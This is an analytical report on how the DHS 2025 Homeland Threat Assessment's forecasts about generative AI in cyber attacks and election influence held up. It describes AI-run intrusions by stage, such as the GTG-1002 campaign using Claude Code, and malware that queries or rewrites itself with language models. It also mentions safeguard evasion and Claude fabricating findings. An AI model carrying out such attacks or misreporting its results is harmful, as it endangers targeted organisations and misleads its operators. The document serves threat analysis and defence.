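# The DHS Homeland Threat Assessment 2025: what it forecast about generative AI and how the forecasts turned out

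## What DHS forecast for 2025, and what had changed since the 2024 edition

The Homeland Threat Assessment (HTA) is a public report in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes the threats it expects the United States to face over the coming year. DHS is responsible for border control, counterterrorism, disaster response and protecting civilian computer networks. Its Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) writes the assessment with contributions from the rest of the department and other intelligence agencies. The news site HSToday named I&A as the source of the 2024 edition. The first edition, published in 2020, described seven categories of threat without ranking them, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases First Homeland Threat Assessment*.

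Most of the intended readers work outside the federal government. MeriTalk's *DHS Warns of Adversarial AI Use in 2024 Cyber Threat Look Ahead* reported that Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, hoped the 2024 edition would help state and local governments, businesses and non-profit groups make "better-informed decisions". WaterISAC's *DHS Releases 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment* (2023), a security notice for water utilities, appeared on 14 September 2023, the day the edition was released. With that edition, DHS also made the HTA its regular means of stating the terrorism threat level, which it had previously stated in separate bulletins. The wording can therefore affect readers' decisions, because a hospital or county that expects slightly better phishing may budget differently from one that expects faster and larger attacks.

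DHS published the 2025 edition on 2 October 2024, five weeks before the presidential election. Rowe's *US Homeland Security Assessment* gives its length as 46 pages. This report takes the edition's wording from press reports, which quote only parts of it, so DHS may have covered subjects that the press reports don't mention.

### The AI judgments in the 2025 edition

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, DHS warned that the technology would add "layers of complexity" to existing threats without anyone intending it.

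DHS expected "malicious cyber actors" to continue using generative AI in 2025 to "incrementally enhance their ability to develop malware, vulnerability scanning, and exploit tools". Malware is hostile software, vulnerability scanning is an automated search for weaknesses in computer systems, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of such a weakness. DHS also expected these actors to get better at social engineering, or tricking people into giving up information, access or money. DHS reasoned that public AI tools had already cut the time and resources attackers needed to write phishing e-mails and scan for weaknesses. It suggested that defenders might respond by automating more of their own work.

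DHS expected China and Russia to keep using generative AI to increase the "scale and scope" of foreign malign influence aimed at Americans. The term means covert or deceptive efforts by one state to shape opinion or politics in another. DHS argued that AI lowers the technical skill this work requires and makes it easier to tailor credible messages to many audiences at once. Daily Sabah's *US suspects Russia, China, Iran may use AI to influence election* reported that Russian operatives had already used generative AI to build websites that passed for American news outlets. On China, Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High* reported that AI was helping influence operators develop, refine and spread disinformation, and that their targets had included US disaster relief. DHS also called Iran "increasingly aggressive" in foreign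 influence, but the example that reached the press, Iranian operatives posing online as activists to encourage protests over Gaza, had no stated link to AI.

The forecast about political violence was much less specific. DHS expected foreign terrorist organizations and domestic violent extremists to use generative AI "to support their operations, messaging, and recruitment", as MeriTalk quoted it. Those three categories cover nearly everything an extremist group does, and the quoted passage contains no estimate of how much AI would help.

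DHS also described attacks on AI systems. Before October 2024, people had found ways around the rules meant to stop chatbots from giving out bomb-making instructions or sensitive data, and others had tampered with openly available data used to train AI models. DHS made only two forward-looking statements about these attacks, and nothing that happened in 2025 could have proved either false. It said the attacks "may" have implications for organizations that hold personal data, such as hospitals and banks, and that tampered data "could" lead to biased or wrong outputs.

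### What was new

The 2024 edition, DHS's *Homeland Threat Assessment* of September 2023, already contained most of this, though with different emphasis.

| Actor and use | 2024 edition | 2025 edition, as the press quoted it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber actors: attack tools | Had begun testing AI-developed malware; AI had the potential to make attacks larger, faster and more evasive | Would continue to use AI to "incrementally enhance" malware, scanning and exploit tools |
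| Cyber actors: social engineering | Spies were using generative AI to improve it | Would continue to improve it with AI |
| Foreign states: influence | Russia, China and Iran were likely to use AI to improve their operations around the 2024 election | China and Russia would use AI to increase the scale and scope of their operations |
| Terrorists and violent extremists | No mention of AI in the terrorism section | Would use AI for operations, messaging and recruitment |
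| Criminals seeking money | No mention of AI in the section on financially motivated cyber attacks | No separate judgment quoted; the general one on cyber actors applies |
| Chemical threats | AI in research raised the potential for new compounds dangerous to public health | No AI judgment quoted |
| AI systems as targets | No mention | Attackers had evaded chatbot safeguards and manipulated training data |

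The clearest addition in the 2025 edition is a general connection between AI and extremists' online activity. In the terrorism section of the 2024 edition, DHS observed that some racially motivated extremists had improved the quality of their videos and online magazines, and it expected extremists to keep using online platforms and encrypted messaging, but it did not connect any of this with AI.

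In the 2024 edition, DHS wrote that AI was improving social engineering, but it made the point under espionage and did not apply it to financial crime. The section on financially motivated attacks, six pages later, covered ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and e-mail hacking schemes, which often depend on social engineering. DHS put losses from the e-mail schemes at more than $2.7 billion in 2022.

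DHS's forecast of more AI use in influence operations in 2025 was less of a change than the press coverage of October 2024 might suggest. DHS had already reported two cases from 2023. In one, a news site under Chinese government control used a generative AI platform to push an old false claim about an American biological weapons laboratory in Kazakhstan. In the other, an account of the Russian broadcaster RT shared a deepfake video, made with AI, that disparaged the US president and other Western leaders. DHS had described Russian use of the new tools as confined to "select cases".

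DHS wrote in 2023 that the growing use of AI in science, above all in biotechnology, could lead to the deliberate or accidental creation of harmful new compounds. Security Management reported a different judgment from the 2025 edition, that domestic extremists and criminals were the most likely to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. It is unclear from that coverage whether DHS repeated, changed or dropped the point about AI.

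### Was "incrementally" a retreat?

Readers took the 2024 edition as a strong warning about cyber attacks. In Nextgov/FCW's *Nation-state actors are exploiting AI for discord and attacks, DHS warns*, James McQuiggan of the security firm KnowBe4 called generative AI a "game changer" for targeted phishing. The 2025 edition's "incrementally" looks like a step back, and in one respect it probably was. In the 2024 executive summary, DHS had stated without qualification that cyber actors were using AI to develop tools that let them compromise more victims and that made "larger-scale, faster, efficient, and more evasive cyber attacks" possible, which is more than an incremental change.

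But the body of the 2024 edition was more cautiously worded than its summary. There DHS used the same adjectives but said the technologies "have the potential to enable" such attacks, and wrote only that attackers had "begun testing" them, against targets that included pipelines and railways. This doesn't contradict the 2025 forecast, which was about how much attackers would gain from the technology in the next year. Much of the apparent retreat comes from comparing that forecast with the 2024 summary.

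The later wording is also bolder in some ways. DHS said in 2023 that attackers had "begun testing" AI, and in October 2024 that they would "continue to use" it. In the sentence that MeriTalk quoted, "incrementally" applies to making malware, scanning and exploit tools, but not to social engineering. DHS also still wrote of AI increasing the scope of "an already rising volume of cyber attacks". DHS seems to have become surer that attackers were using AI, but more modest about what it added to their technical tools. Intelligence agencies are supposed to explain such changes to their readers. The press quoted no explanation, which leaves open whether DHS gave one.

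DHS deserves credit for the word "incrementally," because it makes the forecast easier to prove wrong. Almost any outcome would fit a forecast that attackers will "enhance" their tools, but a sudden large improvement during 2025 would count against a forecast that they will do so incrementally.

### How to score such statements

I&A is part of the US intelligence community, whose analysts all write under Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. *Analytic Standards* requires analysts who express a probability in words to use terms from one of two parallel sets.

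| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable, probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain(ly) | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of terms and requires a note to the reader if they do. The 2024 edition mixes "likely" with "probably" and has no note or key. This does little harm, since both words belong to the same probability band.

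If DHS uses these probability terms consistently, a change in wording can show a change in its judgment. In 2023 it wrote that adversaries "likely will continue" to threaten critical infrastructure such as power and transport. According to Rowe, the corresponding judgment in the 2025 edition used "almost certainly". Taken literally, the probability rose from between 55% and 80% to at least 95%.

The AI judgments fit the table less well. In 2023 DHS wrote that accessible AI tools "likely will bolster our adversaries' tactics". By the table's definition, "likely" leaves at least a one-in-five chance that AI would not help adversaries at all, yet in the next sentence DHS reported that states and cyber attackers were already using it. The 2025 AI judgments mostly don't use the table's terms. DHS wrote "we expect" and "will continue" instead, although NewsNation's *DHS warns of risks around Oct.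 7, November election* (2024) quotes a passage on terrorism from the same edition that does use "likely".

In *Def of Estimative Expressions*, an older survey on the CIA's website, intelligence analysts and policymakers both most often took "will" to mean a 100% probability and "almost certainly" to mean 90%. The essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, also on the CIA's site, likewise uses "almost certainly" for a case that is 90% made, but under the present directive a 90% judgment is only "very likely". Numbers would avoid this ambiguity, and *ICs Struggle to Express* recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency tried them in two of its main product lines in January 1976. Since 100% is too high for a forecast about human behavior, 95% is a reasonable stand-in for "will continue".

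That number makes a simple calculation possible. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, where 1 stands for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Suppose DHS gave 95% to the forecast that Russia would go on using generative AI in its influence campaigns, and Russia did:

(0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025

This score of 0.0025 is close to perfect, but a rule that requires no intelligence service would match it by predicting, with 95% confidence, that adversaries will repeat whatever they did last year. Forecasters measure skill as the improvement over such a baseline, calculated as one minus the ratio of the two scores. Although the forecast was right, its skill was therefore 1 − 0.0025/0.0025, or zero.

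A vaguer word makes the score less certain. If DHS had written "likely" and the event occurred, the score would be between 0.04 (reading "likely" as 80%) and 0.2025 (reading it as 55%), a fivefold difference due only to interpretation.

Forecasters show skill by predicting changes. An analyst might give a 30% chance to some break with past practice when the no-change rule gives it 5%. If the break happens, the analyst scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and the rule scores 0.9025, which gives the analyst a skill of about 0.46. If it doesn't happen, the analyst scores 0.09, worse than the rule's 0.0025. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to lower the risk of being wrong. In most of the quoted AI judgments, DHS predicts that people will continue to do what they were doing. These judgments were easy to get right, though they may still be useful to a water utility that had not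 heard of the practice.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a correct forecast. ODNI wants judgments to make clear the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that someone can check them later. The AI judgments have a date but no baseline or unit, and a verb such as "improve" can cover four questions: whether the use occurred, on what scale, with what effect, and whether AI caused the difference.

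Phishing illustrates the difference between occurrence, scale, effect and causation. A single fraudulent e-mail that investigators trace to a chatbot shows that the use occurred. Measuring scale requires counting the share of all phishing e-mails that attackers wrote with AI, and measuring effect requires finding out how many more people clicked or paid. Establishing causation requires an estimate of what attackers would have achieved without AI. Attacks were already increasing (DHS referred to "an already rising volume"), so a further increase in 2025 would prove little by itself. Evidence tends to be plentiful on occurrence and scarce on causation, so a forecast can prove correct about occurrence while causation, the question most readers care about, remains open.

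A single overall score for the 2025 edition would be falsely precise, because DHS gave no numbers, and a few judgments that mostly predict continuity can't show whether a forecaster was good or just cautious. A separate verdict on each of the four questions is more informative. It is fair to judge the forecasts on events from October 2024, when DHS published them, to December 2025, the end of the year in the title. That period includes the November 2024 election, which DHS warned about in both editions. Events in 2026 can show where a trend was going, but they should not count for or against a forecast about 2025.

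### The edition that did not appear

On the usual schedule, a 2026 edition should have come out in the autumn of 2025. In January 2026 the journalist Ken Klippenstein described a leaked draft, marked "For Official Use Only", in *Leaked Doc*. Its four sections covered border security, critical infrastructure, economic security and public safety, the same subjects as the 2024 edition. In the passages he quoted, DHS called domestic violent extremists the most active terrorist plotters of recent years and added "class-based or economic grievances" to their motives, a phrase he found in no earlier edition. Klippenstein was writing about domestic terrorism. He listed cyber threats among the draft's contents but quoted nothing about AI, so any judgments it made about AI remain unknown.

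DHS does not appear to have published the finished document. In March 2026, National Security Action, an advocacy group critical of the administration, complained in *Donald Trump Has Made the U.S. Vulnerable to Attacks in the Homeland* that no HTA had come out since President Trump took office in January 2025. Newswav reported the same in a news story from those weeks, *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office*. No later release had come to light by early December 2026, which leaves the 2025 edition as the most recent public one.

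Another federal forecast, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published in March, has sections on AI and on cyber threats. It is a separate series with a worldwide scope. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that it skips disinformation, a subject on which DHS had been fairly specific.

Some members of Congress want DHS to publish more about extremists. The *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), which the House Committee on Homeland Security approved 21 to 0, would require DHS to assess terrorist use of generative AI every year and post the unclassified part online. DHS would have to analyze incidents from the previous calendar year in which foreign terrorist organizations or individuals used the technology, or tried to, for propaganda and recruitment or for chemical, biological,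 radiological or nuclear weapons. This public record would provide a baseline for later forecasts about extremists.

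## Cyber operations: from small improvements to attacks run largely by AI

DHS forecast that attackers would use AI to "incrementally enhance" malware, scanning and exploit tools. An intrusion also takes a lot of work after the tools are ready, and that work changed the most in 2025.

Most intrusions have five stages. Attackers choose targets and identify their computers, look for flaws in those computers, and write or adapt code to exploit the flaws. Once inside, they move from machine to machine, often with stolen passwords, and then copy the data they want. AI can save labor at every stage, though more easily at some than others. In 2024, chatbots could already help with the reading needed to find targets and flaws, and with debugging code. Moving through a network is harder to hand over to AI, because every network is different and a mistake can alert the defenders. At the last stage,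 someone has to sort through what may be thousands of stolen files.

### Routine help at the start of 2025

Google's security researchers studied how hackers misused the company's AI assistant, Gemini, during 2024 and published the results on 29 January 2025. TechTarget reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini but had not found novel techniques or vulnerabilities with it. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) listed the main uses as reconnaissance, vulnerability research and writing content. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, later said the benefit to attackers up to that point had mostly been higher productivity.

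"Incrementally" is a fair description, because a hacker who fixes a script in ten minutes instead of an hour gets more done without changing the attack. However, only the last three months of the research came after DHS published its forecast, so the findings mainly show the conditions DHS was extrapolating from.

### Malware that calls on a model while running

In June 2025, Google's researchers found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using malware they named PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL requested commands from a language model over the internet and ran them, whereas ordinary malware carries its commands inside it. The commands gathered documents and information about the infected computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, describes this as Google's first sighting of malware querying a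 language model in a live operation.

They found another program that month, PROMPTFLUX, designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognize it. Its developer had disabled the rewriting feature, and the program could not yet break into anything. Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five families of malware with new AI features in 2025. It had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. One of the three carried text intended to mislead AI-based security software and did not use a model itself.

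The method was new, but its effect in 2025 was probably small. Conventional malware with fixed commands could have stolen the same kinds of documents as PROMPTSTEAL. Using AI also exposed some attackers. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's control server. This information helped Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupt the group's campaign.

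### The September 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying campaign in which Claude was doing most of the hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labeled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* wrongly reported in its opening that 30 or more organizations were breached.

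The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, and connected it to freely available security-testing software. They used their own framework to assign tasks to several copies of Claude, track the results and move each attack from one stage to the next. Claude's safeguards did not stop the campaign at the start, and Anthropic noticed it only after sustained activity. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

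| Stage | Claude's part | The human operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Chose the targets |
| Finding flaws | Looked for weaknesses and tested them | Reviewed the findings |
| Writing code | Wrote code to exploit the flaws | Approved the move to an active attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys and tried them on other systems | Approved the use of stolen credentials |
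| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to copy out |

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. In one break-in the company described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the theft of a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, the operator accounted for about 4% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. At its peak, the campaign sent Claude thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. In a data-extortion case that Anthropic had reported a few months earlier, people still directed the operations closely.

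Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the hackers had to spend time checking its results. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but did not estimate how much of the labor Claude saved went into this checking.

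The 80–90% figure also leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. Even if that estimate is only roughly right, the framework saved a lot of labor, since the hackers could reuse it against each new target.

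### What the critics disputed

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise (traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers). Other organizations could not tell without these traces whether the same hackers had attacked them, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the account "90% Flex 10% Value". heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* also reported that several independent experts had doubts.

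Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That helped those organizations defend themselves, but it left everyone else unable to check the account.

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all familiar and already detectable. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* collected similar opinions, including that AI agents automate attacks hardly better than decades-old tools. This is a good argument against calling the campaign technically novel, and Anthropic itself wrote that the group had relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. It is a weaker argument against the claim about labor, because an old scanning tool only lists possible weaknesses. A person then has to read the list and decide what to try, and in this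 campaign Claude did most of that reading and made many of those decisions.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of DHS that helps protect civilian networks, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign. But she wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, which ones standard tools could have done just as well, or how often people had to step in. Anthropic's estimates do not settle this, because nobody ran the same campaign without AI.

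Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted attention. As evidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and working hours of nine to six with weekends off. China's Foreign Ministry said that the country does not support hacking. Who was responsible makes little difference to the DHS forecast, which was about malicious cyber actors in general.

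### How common were such attacks in 2025?

Google's evidence from the same months looks much less dramatic, and a single campaign can't show how most hackers were working. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reported that in the last quarter of 2025 attackers were becoming more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, but that Google had not seen any state-backed group achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally change the threat. The Chinese group APT31 had used Gemini to analyze possible weaknesses in specific American targets. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used it several days a week to fix code and do research. Hackers were interested in AI agents, which act with little supervision, but Google had not yet seen anyone use the agent capabilities advertised for one underground tool.

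Google published this three months after Anthropic described a campaign run largely by agents. The two companies may have defined a breakthrough differently. They also had different evidence, since each has a detailed view only of its own models.

The largest count, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. Of these accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always malware. Only 6.5%, or 54 accounts, had used it to move through a network. Most of these attackers were therefore using Claude to save labor in preparing attacks, much as DHS had expected.

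Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second half. Developing capabilities fell by 12%, while searching a network for user accounts rose by 8.9%. Such searches usually mean that the attacker is already inside the network.

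GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, though its list of techniques was not unusual. It used 30, compared with a median of 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It scored high because the group had Claude link the techniques together and carry them out, which a simple count does not measure.

These percentages cover only the attackers Anthropic caught whose accounts had enough detail for the researchers to classify. The 6.5% is therefore not an estimate for all hackers, or even for all who use Claude. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

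Provider threat reports (accounts by AI companies of misuse on their own systems) are strong evidence that a particular misuse happened, and of how, because the company can see the attacker's requests and the model's replies, which an investigator examining a victim's computer rarely can. But the companies don't know how many attacks happened in total, so they can't say what share involved AI. They also can't see what happens on a rival's model, or on an open-weight model that hackers run on their own machines. PROMPTSTEAL, for instance, used a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so its requests would not have appeared in the logs of Gemini or Claude.

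The companies also choose what to publish, and they have products to sell. Anthropic ended its account of the September campaign by recommending AI for cyber defense and calling Claude's abilities crucial to it. That is no reason to dismiss the account, which includes Claude's embarrassing errors, but outside confirmation would help a lot.

### What happened in 2026

The reports from 2026 fall mostly or wholly outside the forecast period, but they show that the September campaign was not a one-off.

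In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that its researchers believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. This one let an attacker with a valid password get around the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

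The evidence for AI's role was in the code, which had textbook formatting, lengthy explanations and an invented severity score, all typical of a language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, but did not think the model was Gemini. Google therefore had no record of the conversation and could not say how much of the discovery was the model's work. The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, where a developer had wrongly assumed that something was safe to trust. Conventional scanners often miss such mistakes because the program appears to work correctly.

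Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covered December 2025 to August 2026, reported that the way of working Anthropic had first seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals acting alone. In one case, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security software had detected its malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them connected with Ukraine, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

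Anthropic also described a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to search for unknown flaws around the clock. One of their automated processes found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. In a separate case, criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then copied login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. According to CyberScoop, the findings show that state hackers no longer have the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals.

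These cases offer limited support for that conclusion, because Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones and wrote that they "aren't typical misuse." They do show that people with modest resources could run such operations by 2026. The cyber cases all involved Claude models less capable than the company's best.

### How the intelligence agencies described the threat

ODNI's worldwide assessments gave less detail than DHS had. In the March 2025 edition, ODNI wrote that China's military probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". ODNI put this under technology and did not mention AI in the section on China's cyber operations.

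ODNI's only comment on hacking in the AI section of the 2026 edition was that the technology has the potential to "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations". The separate cyber section again did not mention AI, even where ODNI noted that ransomware groups were moving to faster attacks in larger numbers.

Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, was more direct when she presented the assessment to the Senate. She said in the prepared statement from ODNI (2026) that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats and would make both attackers and defenders faster and more effective. Her example was an August 2025 extortion operation against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. She did not mention the September espionage campaign, which was the stronger example. "Likely" was cautious, since Anthropic had published evidence four months earlier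 that the acceleration had begun.

### Was "incrementally" right?

For most of the forecast period, AI brought small improvements to cyber operations. Until the summer of 2025, most known cases involved hackers using AI to do familiar work faster, and most of the accounts in Anthropic's larger sample were still using it that way into 2026. Malware that called on language models was a new idea, but it had not yet made much difference to victims.

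By the end of the period, DHS's forecast of small improvements was wrong about the most advanced attacks. The September campaign came in the twelfth of the fifteen months, and going from a model that helps a hacker write code to one that carries out most of an intrusion is more than a small improvement. DHS could fairly answer that its sentence was about tools, and that GTG-1002 used mostly ordinary ones. On that narrow reading, the forecast held through 2025. But it would have given a hospital or water utility little reason to expect that a few operators could soon attack 30 organizations at once. DHS's summary from the year before, which warned of "larger-scale, faster" attacks, was closer to what happened.

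## Election influence: more content, little measured effect on voters

The presidential election of 5 November 2024 soon tested DHS's forecast about foreign influence. In *Russia, Iran, China expected to use AI*, a Reuters story from the day of release, Hesson quoted DHS as expecting the three countries to use "a blend of subversive, undeclared, criminal, and coercive tactics" to undermine Americans' confidence in their institutions. The headline tied AI to all three countries, but the sentence about AI that MeriTalk quoted named only China and Russia.

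An influence operation has to complete several steps to change a vote. Its staff write an article or make a video, then publish it through a fake news outlet or fake accounts that hide its origin. They have to get it in front of Americans, often by persuading real people to share it. Some of the people who see it have to believe it, and some of those people have to vote differently or stay home as a result.

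Generative AI makes the first step much cheaper and helps with the second by filling fake news sites with articles and generating profile pictures for fake accounts. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model could now do much of that writing. But the agency also reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, and cheaper writing does not bring in an audience. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for this reason that distribution is the bottleneck.

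### What officials saw

In a separate analysis of AI and the election from May 2024, which ABC News obtained, DHS warned that fake audio or video could tell voters that a polling station had closed or that voting hours had changed (Margolin and Pezenik, 2024, *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence*). A well-timed fake might do its damage before anyone could correct it. DHS's example was a January 2024 robocall in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. A political consultant was behind the call, not a foreign state. The consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician, who made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. PolitiFact thought the case stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

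Nine days before the HTA appeared, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) described how Russia, Iran and China were using AI. Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iran was using AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. China was using AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to inflame arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but ODNI did not think China was using AI to affect the election's outcome.

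All three countries were therefore already using AI to target American audiences when DHS correctly forecast that Russia and China would continue to do so.

ODNI added that AI was speeding up influence operations but had not transformed them. An official quoted in Connecticut Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024) said foreign operators had been slow to get around the safeguards in AI tools without being caught, develop sophisticated models of their own, and target and distribute the resulting content well.

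The October updates changed little. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) repeated that Russia preferred Donald Trump, that Iran preferred Kamala Harris, and that China was not trying to influence the presidential race. Two weeks later, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) forecast more foreign activity before election day, including posts likely to be AI-generated. ODNI also judged that foreign actors "almost certainly" could not manipulate the election process enough to affect the presidential result without detection. That judgment did not cover whether propaganda could change voters' minds.

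The most detailed official account of how a Russian operation used AI came after the vote. On 31 December 2024, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* announced sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization working with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Its staff used generative AI to write false stories quickly and spread them across at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, so that each site seemed to confirm the others. The sites fit DHS's October description of fake American outlets, though Treasury did not connect the two.

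The GRU helped pay for a server to run the AI tools and for the rent on the apartment that housed it. The center built the server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would have blocked its work. If the models also ran on that server, no AI company could have seen the requests, and the center had found a way past the first of the three obstacles. Treasury also sanctioned a body within Iran's Revolutionary Guards that had been planning to stir up American voters since at least 2023, but did not claim that the Iranians had used AI.

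### The best-known fakes often needed no AI

One of the most widely seen Russian fakes of the campaign was a video that used actors. In it, a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run that never happened, and the website of a made-up San Francisco television station carried the story. Millions of people watched the video on X and TikTok, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Says Biggest Election Influence Threats Come From Russia, Iran, China*. ODNI judged that Russian operators had staged it.

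It is sometimes hard to tell how a video was faked. In another video, also seen by millions, a man claimed to be a former student of Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, and accused Walz of abuse. The real former student said the man was impersonating him. DFRLab's *What to expect from foreign threat actors following the 2024 US election* called the video AI-generated. Treasury, apparently describing the same video, said only that the Moscow center had "manipulated" it.

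The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis covered all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the analysis estimated what the same fake would have cost without AI, for instance with a hired video editor or voice actor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. It also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by mislabeling real footage, were seven times as common as AI fakes in the US election.

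AI should make the most difference to operations that want thousands of articles a month, because a few hundred dollars for each would be a serious expense. An intelligence service that wants one good video can easily afford that amount.

### What AI did for one propaganda site

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measured that difference using a nearly complete record of DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. From then on, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the site sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including reminders of the political slant the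 operators had requested.

The study covered 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After DC Weekly adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline. They could not rule out that something else, such as a larger budget, had changed at the same time.

The range of topics also widened. To measure it, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that divided each article among 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

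H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not necessarily that the whole site covered more. Using a second method, the researchers scored articles for particular subjects and found much more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

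The site could already copy stories with almost no effort, but only from sources that shared its slant. With a model, it could take a story from a mainstream or Russian-language outlet and add the slant, a real gain in what DHS called "scale and scope".

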